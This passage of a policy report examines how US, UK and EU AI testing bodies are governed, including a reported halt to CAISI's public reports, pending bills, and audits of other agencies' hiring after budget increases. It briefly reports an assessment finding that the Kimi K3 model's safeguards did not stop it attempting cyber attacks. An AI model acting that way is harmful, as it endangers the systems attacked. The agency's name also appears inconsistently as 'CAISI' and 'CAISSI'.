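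The order to stop publishing became public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, which also relies on unnamed sources. They said officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI could still test models and share the results within government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

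The halt was not total, as CAISSI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in late July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. But Kimi K3 was a foreign model whose weights anyone could download, so the assessment doesn't show that CAISSI could have published a similar one on an American model.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while still running the rest of the agency. Some later accounts say the White House pushed Fall out too, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than in Burns's case.

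Senators from both parties asked the administration to be more open about its work on AI, and their requests became more insistent in August. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISSI publish as much of its research as possible. On 4 August, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced that five Democratic senators wanted to know how the government judges a model's risk. A letter from the same month gave the administration 30 days to explain the standards it uses to limit access to models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

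Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most specific questions about CAISSI on 13 August. He asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the missing web page and the block on reports, and to explain why CAISSI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISSI was supposed to research that subject and publish evaluations where appropriate. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, but it is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

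Reports in October described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, however, two unnamed former officials told ABC News that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to one of its offices informally. It isn't clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

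Even the reported arrangement may be out of date. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Cairncross lost his post in November. His temporary replacement is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had already put in charge of AI policy. Clayton will keep his other duties while the nominee for the post, Kirsten Davies, seeks Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If CAISSI's officials do report to the cyber office, they now answer to the head of the intelligence agencies.

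### Does moving closer to the White House help?

Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. The reported halt makes this more plausible, because Cairncross helped order it and was then due to manage some of the people whose reports it stopped. But nobody has produced an example of the White House changing a CAISI result.

Hostility to a company can distort testing, as can deference to industry. This administration took Anthropic's models off the market and apparently rejected a director because he had worked there. An official who dislikes a company could exaggerate a bad result about its model as easily as a friendly official could bury one. Outsiders can check for either only if CAISSI publishes enough of its methods and scores.

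Others think a closer relationship could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The June episode supports them on influence, since testers who work alongside decision-makers are more likely to be heard. There is also some support on money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISSI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to attract talented people for short tours of duty. But CAISSI's appropriation hasn't grown so far, and losing three senior people to another building would weaken a very small team.

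AISI's experience suggests that a testing body can have influence in government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and the interim director appointed in 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISSI has, partly because of its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has kept publishing throughout. Moving CAISSI closer to the White House therefore doesn't require stopping its reports, and stopping them does more harm than the move.

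Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Attackers who read that a model is good at breaking one type of industrial controller learn which model to use and what to target, and the people who run those controllers may need months to fix them. CAISSI can't explain exactly how a model failed a biological weapons test without giving away part of the answer.

This is a better reason to withhold details or delay a report than to publish nothing. AISI's public report on Mythos Preview warned defenders without giving anyone a method. And the argument hardly applies to propaganda in Chinese models, since a hacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats it. Budd argues that publishing results helps other researchers and warns businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, criticises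 the wider secrecy around testing from a libertarian position.

The executive order probably makes secrecy more likely to last. It sets up classified cyber tests outside CAISSI and, as Budd notes, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The director has an incentive to withhold them, because an intelligence agency gets far more blame for publishing something dangerous than credit for publishing something useful.

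### What a law would protect

Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISSI a legal basis, so a future administration couldn't close it without Congress. It would do less for CAISSI's independence. The table shows how the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee considered in June, would have applied to this year's events.

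| Event in 2026 | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Burns's removal | No. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and nothing limits dismissal |
| The halt to reports | Perhaps. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to |
| No permanent director after July | No. The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
| CAISSI's weak voice on export controls | Partly. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy |
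| The move of senior staff | Probably not, although the centre itself would have to stay in NIST |

The publication clause is weaker than it looks because it lets the director decide whether to publish. A White House official who ordered a halt would be overriding a choice that Congress had given the director, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time would probably obey. CAISSI would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided. A clause requiring publication within, say, six months, with an exception for dangerous details, would protect the reports much better.

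The bill would make it harder for an administration to quietly ignore CAISSI. CAISSI's director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, without going through the commerce secretary. Each year the secretary would have to tell Congress about CAISSI's budget, goals and any staff shortages. CAISSI could share information with AISI and similar bodies, but not with those in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

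The bill would give CAISSI no power over developers. Testing agreements would stay voluntary, and the text expressly rules out any power to regulate or enforce. The whole section would expire after five years, so if the bill became law this month, CAISSI would lose its legal basis again in December 2031.

### Where the bills stand

No bill to establish CAISSI in law has passed either chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

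H.R. 9363 has got furthest. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call, but the full House does not seem to have voted on it since. The Senate's version, *S. 3952* (2026), went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 26 February. It could struggle there because the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, helped block an earlier version in 2024. Supporters had hoped to attach that version to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but failed because a few Republican senators objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

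The broader Great American AI Act never got past a discussion draft, largely because most Democrats disliked how far it would override state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan took parts of it forward as the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the developer. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, complained that the July text was drafted with little thought for the office that would do this work. Trahan has since revised the bill.

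Congress may be moving beyond CAISSI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three current proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These proposals would at last connect testing to decisions about models, but it is unclear whether CAISSI would become part of the new regulator, supply it with tests or compete with it for staff.

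### Has AISI gained from having no powers?

One argument against giving AISI legal powers is that developers cooperate because it has none. A company that shows AISI a fault before release gets free advice. If AISI could impose fines, it might use what it was told as evidence against the company, whose lawyers would then want to approve every answer. Engineers on both sides would probably share less, and more slowly.

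There is some evidence that developers give more access to bodies that can't penalise them. Developers gave AISI versions of their models without key safeguards, which is deeper access than they were required to give. When Anthropic offered an EU body access to Mythos, it chose ENISA, the cyber security agency, which can't fine the company under the AI Act. But Mythos was mainly a cyber risk, so ENISA was a natural choice.

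CAISSI's record weakens the argument, and so does AISI's own history. CAISSI has no legal powers either, yet Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISSI. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let AISI test their models before release, despite their promises at the Bletchley summit. AISI had no more legal power then than it has now. Since then it has gained mostly staff, experience and a record of finding faults that developers wanted to know about.

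A testing body's weakness may help it a little in getting developers to cooperate, but its competence seems to matter more. Developers may also cooperate partly to avoid a law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to legislate to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Two years later, AISI is still a directorate of a ministry. If developers become confident that no law is coming, they will have one less reason to cooperate.

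Parliament could keep most of the benefit by giving AISI a right to test models and publish its findings, while leaving any penalties to a separate regulator. Even that might not have prevented September's 17-day interruption. A developer facing a British law and a conflicting request from the White House could not have complied with both, and the White House has shown that it can take a model off the market.

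### Is the EU AI Office independent enough?

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three but formally has little independence. The AI Act treats the office as part of the Commission, so the powers to order fixes and impose fines belong to the Commission. This gives the office's staff some protection, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A French minister, for example, can't order the office to treat a French developer leniently.

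They offer no protection from the commissioners themselves, who have other priorities. The Commission negotiates trade with the US, where most frontier developers are based, and wants Europe to build and use more AI. The office has a similar conflict, since the Commission set it up in 2024 with units to promote AI as well as a unit to check its safety. The Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to be independent and impartial, but it puts the Commission, a political body, in charge of supervising the most powerful models.

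A competition case suggests how trade concerns could affect the AI Office. In September 2025 the European Commission postponed a fine on Google over its advertising business, reportedly because the trade commissioner objected. It announced a €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so trade concerns seem to have delayed enforcement but not stopped it. No similar case involving the AI Office has come to light, though its enforcement powers are only four months old. The reported plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic is mild evidence that commissioners are willing to use those powers.

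Outside checks work better against too much enforcement than too little. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU courts, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has ignored a dangerous model would find it very hard to sue. The panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal warning, but the office can decline to act on it.

Turning the office into a separate agency would be difficult, because the EU courts limit how much discretion the Commission can hand over. A simpler safeguard would be to publish the office's technical findings, without trade secrets or dangerous details, whenever the Commission closes a case. Commissioners could still decide against acting, but they would have to publicly explain why.

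## What happened when other technical agencies got more money?

Several older agencies have also had to compete with higher-paying companies for technical experts. Auditors found mixed results when they checked what some of these agencies achieved with extra money or special hiring powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired more people than it had planned and halved the time it took to review generic drugs. At the US road safety agency, the office that looks for faulty cars grew by 63% but opened no more investigations than before.

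Extra money helped most where an agency had a clear task, the legal authority to do it and permission to hire quickly. Special hiring powers achieved little in their first few years, mostly because agencies hardly used them.

| Case | New money | Posts | Special powers | Time | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, generic drugs | About $1.5 billion in fees over five years | 923 hires planned, 1,176 made | Hiring outside ordinary competition | 3 years | Reviews took half as long |
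| FDA, medical products | No separate sum | No target; 1,150 people on the new pay scale | Direct appointment, pay up to $400,000 | Almost 5 years | Helpful, but the FDA didn't measure how much |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Budget for about 2,880 staff | 400 hires planned, 281 made | Its own hiring rules; more powers in 2024 | 1 year | Slow hiring, unreliable records |
| Road safety agency, defects office | No figure | Staff rose from 54 to 88 | None identified | 5 years | Late investigations, missing records |
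| UK Vaccine Taskforce | £2.9 billion of contracts | No figure | Emergency rules | 8 months | Fast and effective buying |

### The fees that halved a waiting time

Generic drugs, which are copies of branded drugs, need the FDA's approval before they can be sold in the US. By 2012, applications were arriving faster than the agency could review them. Congress let the FDA charge the industry about $299 million a year for five years, and in return the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would review applications. The law also let the FDA hire people for this work outside the ordinary competitive process for three years, so the extra money was not the only change.

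The FDA planned to hire 923 people by the end of fiscal 2015 and hired 1,176, according to GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017). The time for an application's first review fell from 28 months for drugs submitted in fiscal 2012 to about 14 months for those submitted in fiscal 2015. The FDA reviewed 89% of the 2015 applications within 15 months, after promising to review 60%.

It took the agency two years to start spending the money as fast as it came in.

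| Fiscal year | Fees collected | Fees committed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $298 million | $121 million | 41% |
| 2014 | $327 million | $226 million | 69% |
| 2015 | $285 million | $332 million | 116% |
| 2016 | $315 million | $373 million | 118% |

At the end of 2014 the FDA had $278 million in unspent fees, almost a full year's income. The agency was still building up, so this did not mean it had more money than it could use. In 2013, it had committed 86% of that year's fee spending to things other than staff, such as computer systems, laboratory equipment and a reorganisation. Annual staff costs then rose from $18 million to $181 million in three years. GAO criticised the FDA for having no plan for its reserve, but did not conclude that the fees were too high.

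Unspent money is therefore weak evidence in the first year or two after a large increase. If AISI has spent only half of its extra £120 million by 2028, it might be unable to find enough good people, or it might be at the stage the FDA had reached in 2014.

The FDA's success was real but more limited than the halved review time suggests. Companies submitted about 1,600 applications in fiscal 2014 and only about 500 in 2015, so the drugs reviewed in 14 months were submitted in an unusually quiet year. Pink Sheet's *Generic Drugs* reported that more than 900 applications were still waiting at the end of 2016. A later GAO audit found that the FDA approved only 12% of applications in the first round of review. For most companies, the faster first review therefore ended without approval, though it told them sooner what to fix.

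### What the FDA did with higher pay

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave the FDA much stronger powers to hire staff who work on drugs, medical devices and other medical products. The agency can appoint a scientist it meets at a conference without advertising the job or ranking other applicants, as long as it documents that she is qualified and outstanding. It can pay up to $400,000, compared with an ordinary ceiling of $172,500 for non-executive staff in Washington in 2021.

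The FDA was slow to use its new pay scale, which is close to what some members of Congress now want for CAISI. GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022) reports that only 379 employees were on the scale almost four years after the law passed. A year later, 1,150 were, about 6% of the FDA's staff. An earlier FDA analysis had found that most people on the scale already worked at the agency before moving to it.

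Raising the pay of existing staff can still be worthwhile if they would otherwise have left. Retention improved after 2018, but FDA officials admitted that the pandemic and generous remote-work rules may have helped. The agency didn't compare hiring times under its different hiring powers, so GAO couldn't tell how much faster the new one was.

Officials gave several reasons for the limited use. The FDA had nine ways to hire people, each with its own approvals and pay limits. Managers used to the ordinary process found it time-consuming to write a case that a particular person was outstanding. MITRE, a consultancy the FDA hired to review the scheme, found that some of the agency's centres had added their own restrictions, which caused further delays.

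The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which oversees vaccines and blood products, restricted the number of people on the new pay scale because it feared that its relatively small budget couldn't sustain the higher salaries. Relaxing the pay ceiling had made the budget the limit again. The same could happen at CAISSI if Congress removed the limit on specially paid experts but left its budget at $10 million.

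Even the higher salaries didn't match industry's. The FDA's analysis of 2019 data found that the midpoint salary for one kind of supervising lawyer was 10% below the market median, and the gap was wider for more senior jobs.

The Cures Act also expanded a separate scheme for senior scientists from 500 places to 2,000, with pay of up to $400,000. *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the health department, which includes the FDA, had not used the new powers more than three years later. A bill that gives CAISI more special posts would therefore help only if someone in the Commerce Department had the time and incentive to fill them.

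GAO recommended that the FDA write a workforce plan with ways to measure its progress. The FDA finished the plan in January 2024, and GAO closed its recommendations.

### Funded posts the nuclear regulator couldn't fill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and recovers most of its costs through fees. In fiscal 2023 it wanted to hire 400 people, partly to replace staff nearing retirement and partly to review new reactor designs. It hired 281 people and lost 199 employees, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024). It ended the year with 2,722 employees and a budget for about 2,880, which left roughly 160 funded posts empty.

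The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took an average of 148 days to hire someone, compared with 101 in the rest of the federal government. Only one of the 24 mid-sized agencies was slower. Although the NRC is exempt from the ordinary federal hiring rules, it was still running open competitions much like other agencies'. The Office of Personnel Management told the auditors that the NRC should make more use of its exemption.

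The auditors traced much of the delay to the human resources office. It had too few support staff and high turnover, and one specialist said learning "the NRC way" of doing things could take two years. A former specialist said it took 35 minutes to enter a single change to one hire's information in three computer systems. More money could have fixed some of this, but only if the NRC had spent it on recruiters and software before it tried to recruit 400 people. The NRC eventually added human resources staff, who needed time to learn the job.

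An AI testing body could make the same mistake. A government that doubles AISI's budget will probably think first of engineers and computing power. But if AISI has to hire 100 people in a year, a few good recruiters may help more than another team of researchers.

The NRC's records also listed 161 candidates who had declined an offer in 2023, but gave no useful explanation for half of them. Those candidates may have wanted more money, disliked the location or grown tired of waiting, and each reason would need a different remedy. The records had complete hiring times for only about 65% of outside recruits, which makes the 148-day average less certain.

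Keeping people seemed to be easier. About 7.4% of staff left during the year, and the inspector general judged the NRC effective at retention. But GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the agency had difficulty both hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. Both findings could be right, since an average across 2,700 people can hide a shortage in one specialism.

In 2024 another law, the ADVANCE Act, gave the NRC more freedom over hiring and pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency can have up to 210 people at a time in specially filled posts and can appoint another 20 each year for four-year terms. Their pay can't exceed $209,600 in 2026, only $12,400 above the ordinary federal ceiling. Exchange Monitor's *NRC Forecasts up to $5.5M in ADVANCE Act Pay Increases* reports that the NRC expected to spend only $2.3 million to $5.5 million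 on the new hires and on raises for existing staff.

There doesn't seem to be an audit of these powers yet, and they have hardly been tested fairly, because the agency was under a hiring freeze by mid-2025. NRC staff told a public briefing that each exception needed senior approval and had to match a list agreed with OPM, and that they had posted only three vacancies by early June. Each of those posts also had to be fully funded, but funding was not enough without an exception to the freeze.

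The NRC grew significantly after 2005 because it expected new reactor work. By 2017 it had cut 587 posts from its 2011 peak, according to an earlier GAO audit. An agency that hires for a predicted rush of work can end up with too many people as well as too few.

### More car investigators, but no more investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American cars and can make manufacturers recall faulty ones. In 2015 government auditors criticised its Office of Defects Investigation for weak data analysis, poor training and too few staff, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). The agency reorganised the office in 2016 and increased its staff from 54 that year to 88 in 2021.

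The number of formal investigations at NHTSA barely changed, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). NHTSA opened an average of 18 preliminary and 5 in-depth investigations a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and 4 a year from 2018 to 2021.

The auditors also found that 33 of the 35 investigations they examined had run past the office's own time targets. A preliminary investigation is supposed to take 120 days, but those from 2018 and 2019 had been open for 617 days on average, and those from 2021 for 296. Half of the investigations in the 2021 sample were still open, so their final average will be higher and the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

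The number of investigations is a poor measure of the office's work, because manufacturers often recall a car once the office starts asking questions, before it opens a formal investigation. In 2019 the office oversaw 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles and received more than 75,000 consumer complaints. The extra staff may have spent their time on this work. AISI could have a similar problem if Parliament judged it by how many models it tested, because that count would leave out faults that developers fixed quietly after a phone call.

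Still, some of the delays had little to do with staff numbers. Investigators had to wait for managers to approve their work and for manufacturers to answer questions. When one manufacturer asked for more time in April 2021, the office's leaders agreed that month but didn't tell the investigator, who didn't draft the paperwork until October. The auditors also found that 41% of records lacked the score meant to show which possible defects were most urgent. Other problems did involve money, including a budget shortfall that delayed a single computer system for the office's data.

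NHTSA got more money from the 2021 infrastructure law, after almost all of this growth. Its 2023 budget request included 26 more enforcement posts and 22 for fuel economy, according to Open Road Law Blog's *Update on the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law* (2023). NHTSA also promised faster work on automated driving. That would make it a good comparison for AI testing, but no auditor seems to have checked how many of these posts it filled, or whether it found the experts on automated driving that it needed.

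There is reason to doubt that it could have measured this well. Shortly before the new money arrived, GAO reviewed the transport department's planning for automated vehicles. It found that the department had not listed cyber security among the skills it needed to oversee them, and had left statisticians and mathematicians out of its surveys of staff skills. GAO wrote in 2026 that the department still hadn't consistently assessed gaps in its most important posts.

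NHTSA says the money helped. In its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), the agency partly credits the 2021 law for the 37 final rules it completed in three years. But it had finished only 4 of the 11 rules the law required. In an earlier review of late rules, officials and experts told GAO that the causes included resources, the administration's priorities and the difficulty of the subject. GAO also found weak scheduling.

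An agency can take years to build a technical team and then lose much of it in a few months. NHTSA soon lost whatever staff it had gained. It had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026, a fall of 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Many took early retirement in 2025 while the agency was investigating self-driving and driver assistance systems, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

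### Eight months to buy 267 million doses

The Vaccine Taskforce is the most direct precedent for AISI, because the British government modelled AISI's predecessor on it in 2023. Ministers created the taskforce in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. By December, it had signed five contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). By comparison, the EU AI Office took almost as long to award a €9 million tender.

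Only one of the vaccines had approval at the time, so the government knew it was paying for some that might fail. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said the government had worked "quickly and effectively" to secure them. Governments rarely accept this much risk of waste. A testing body that accepted it could pay three suppliers to develop a difficult new test and expect one to produce something useful.

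The auditors also judged the vaccination programme as a whole to be value for money. *The Covid-19 vaccination programme* (2022), an article by the health think tank The King's Fund, calls this verdict "incredibly rare" for the National Audit Office. Only about 4% of doses went to waste, when planners had expected 15% to 20%. But much of the credit belongs to the health service, which gave the injections, rather than to the taskforce, which bought the vaccines.

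These audits are good evidence that a government can buy quickly in an emergency. They are much weaker evidence about building expertise, because their published findings cover doses and deliveries, not how the taskforce found its experts or how many stayed. The taskforce's work moved to a different department in August 2021. When model testers leave, they take much of what they have learned with them, whereas departing vaccine buyers can hand over signed contracts.

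### Do these cases resemble AI testing?

The FDA's success depended heavily on its legal authority. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to apply, pay the fee and provide the data, so hiring more reviewers soon led to more reviews. AISI and CAISI can't require AI developers to do any of this. The EU AI Office has powers closer to the FDA's, but developers don't need its approval before they release a model.

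The legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee quick answers. NHTSA can demand documents from manufacturers, but its investigations still ran late while it waited for answers and approved extensions. If the EU AI Office sets a deadline of 30 days and routinely grants another 60, its powers will be less useful than they appear.

The FDA also had established methods. Its reviewers mainly had to check whether a generic drug had the same active ingredient as the original and worked in the same way, so the agency could predict roughly how many people it needed and promise a review within 15 months. AI testers are still working out what to measure, and a body that hired 100 more of them might at first produce more research than finished evaluations. The research would be useful, but the body would appear to be failing by the standards the auditors applied to generic drug reviews.

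AISI also has to keep up with faster change than the FDA did. The FDA took three years to hire its 1,176 people. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber abilities would double more than seven times in that period. A generic drug stays the same while the FDA recruits someone to review it, but a test that AISI designs for one model may be too easy for the next.

Hiring is probably harder for AI bodies, too. The FDA reported in 2018 that it paid at least 20% less than the private sector in ten of its most important occupations. The gap between a NIST expert's maximum salary and median pay at AI companies is about twice that. But AI testing bodies need far fewer people than the FDA did.

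The taskforce had a single goal and could expect to close once it had enough vaccines. People will work long hours for a year in an emergency, and ministers will set aside ordinary rules for that long. Both are much harder to sustain when a new frontier model comes out every few weeks and the work has no obvious end.

Four agencies are a small sample, and audits tend to make agencies look worse than they are because auditors look for problems. NHTSA's defects office might have done even worse without its 34 extra people. None of the auditors could compare an agency with an identical one that had received no extra money, so even the FDA's result doesn't show exactly how much the fees achieved.
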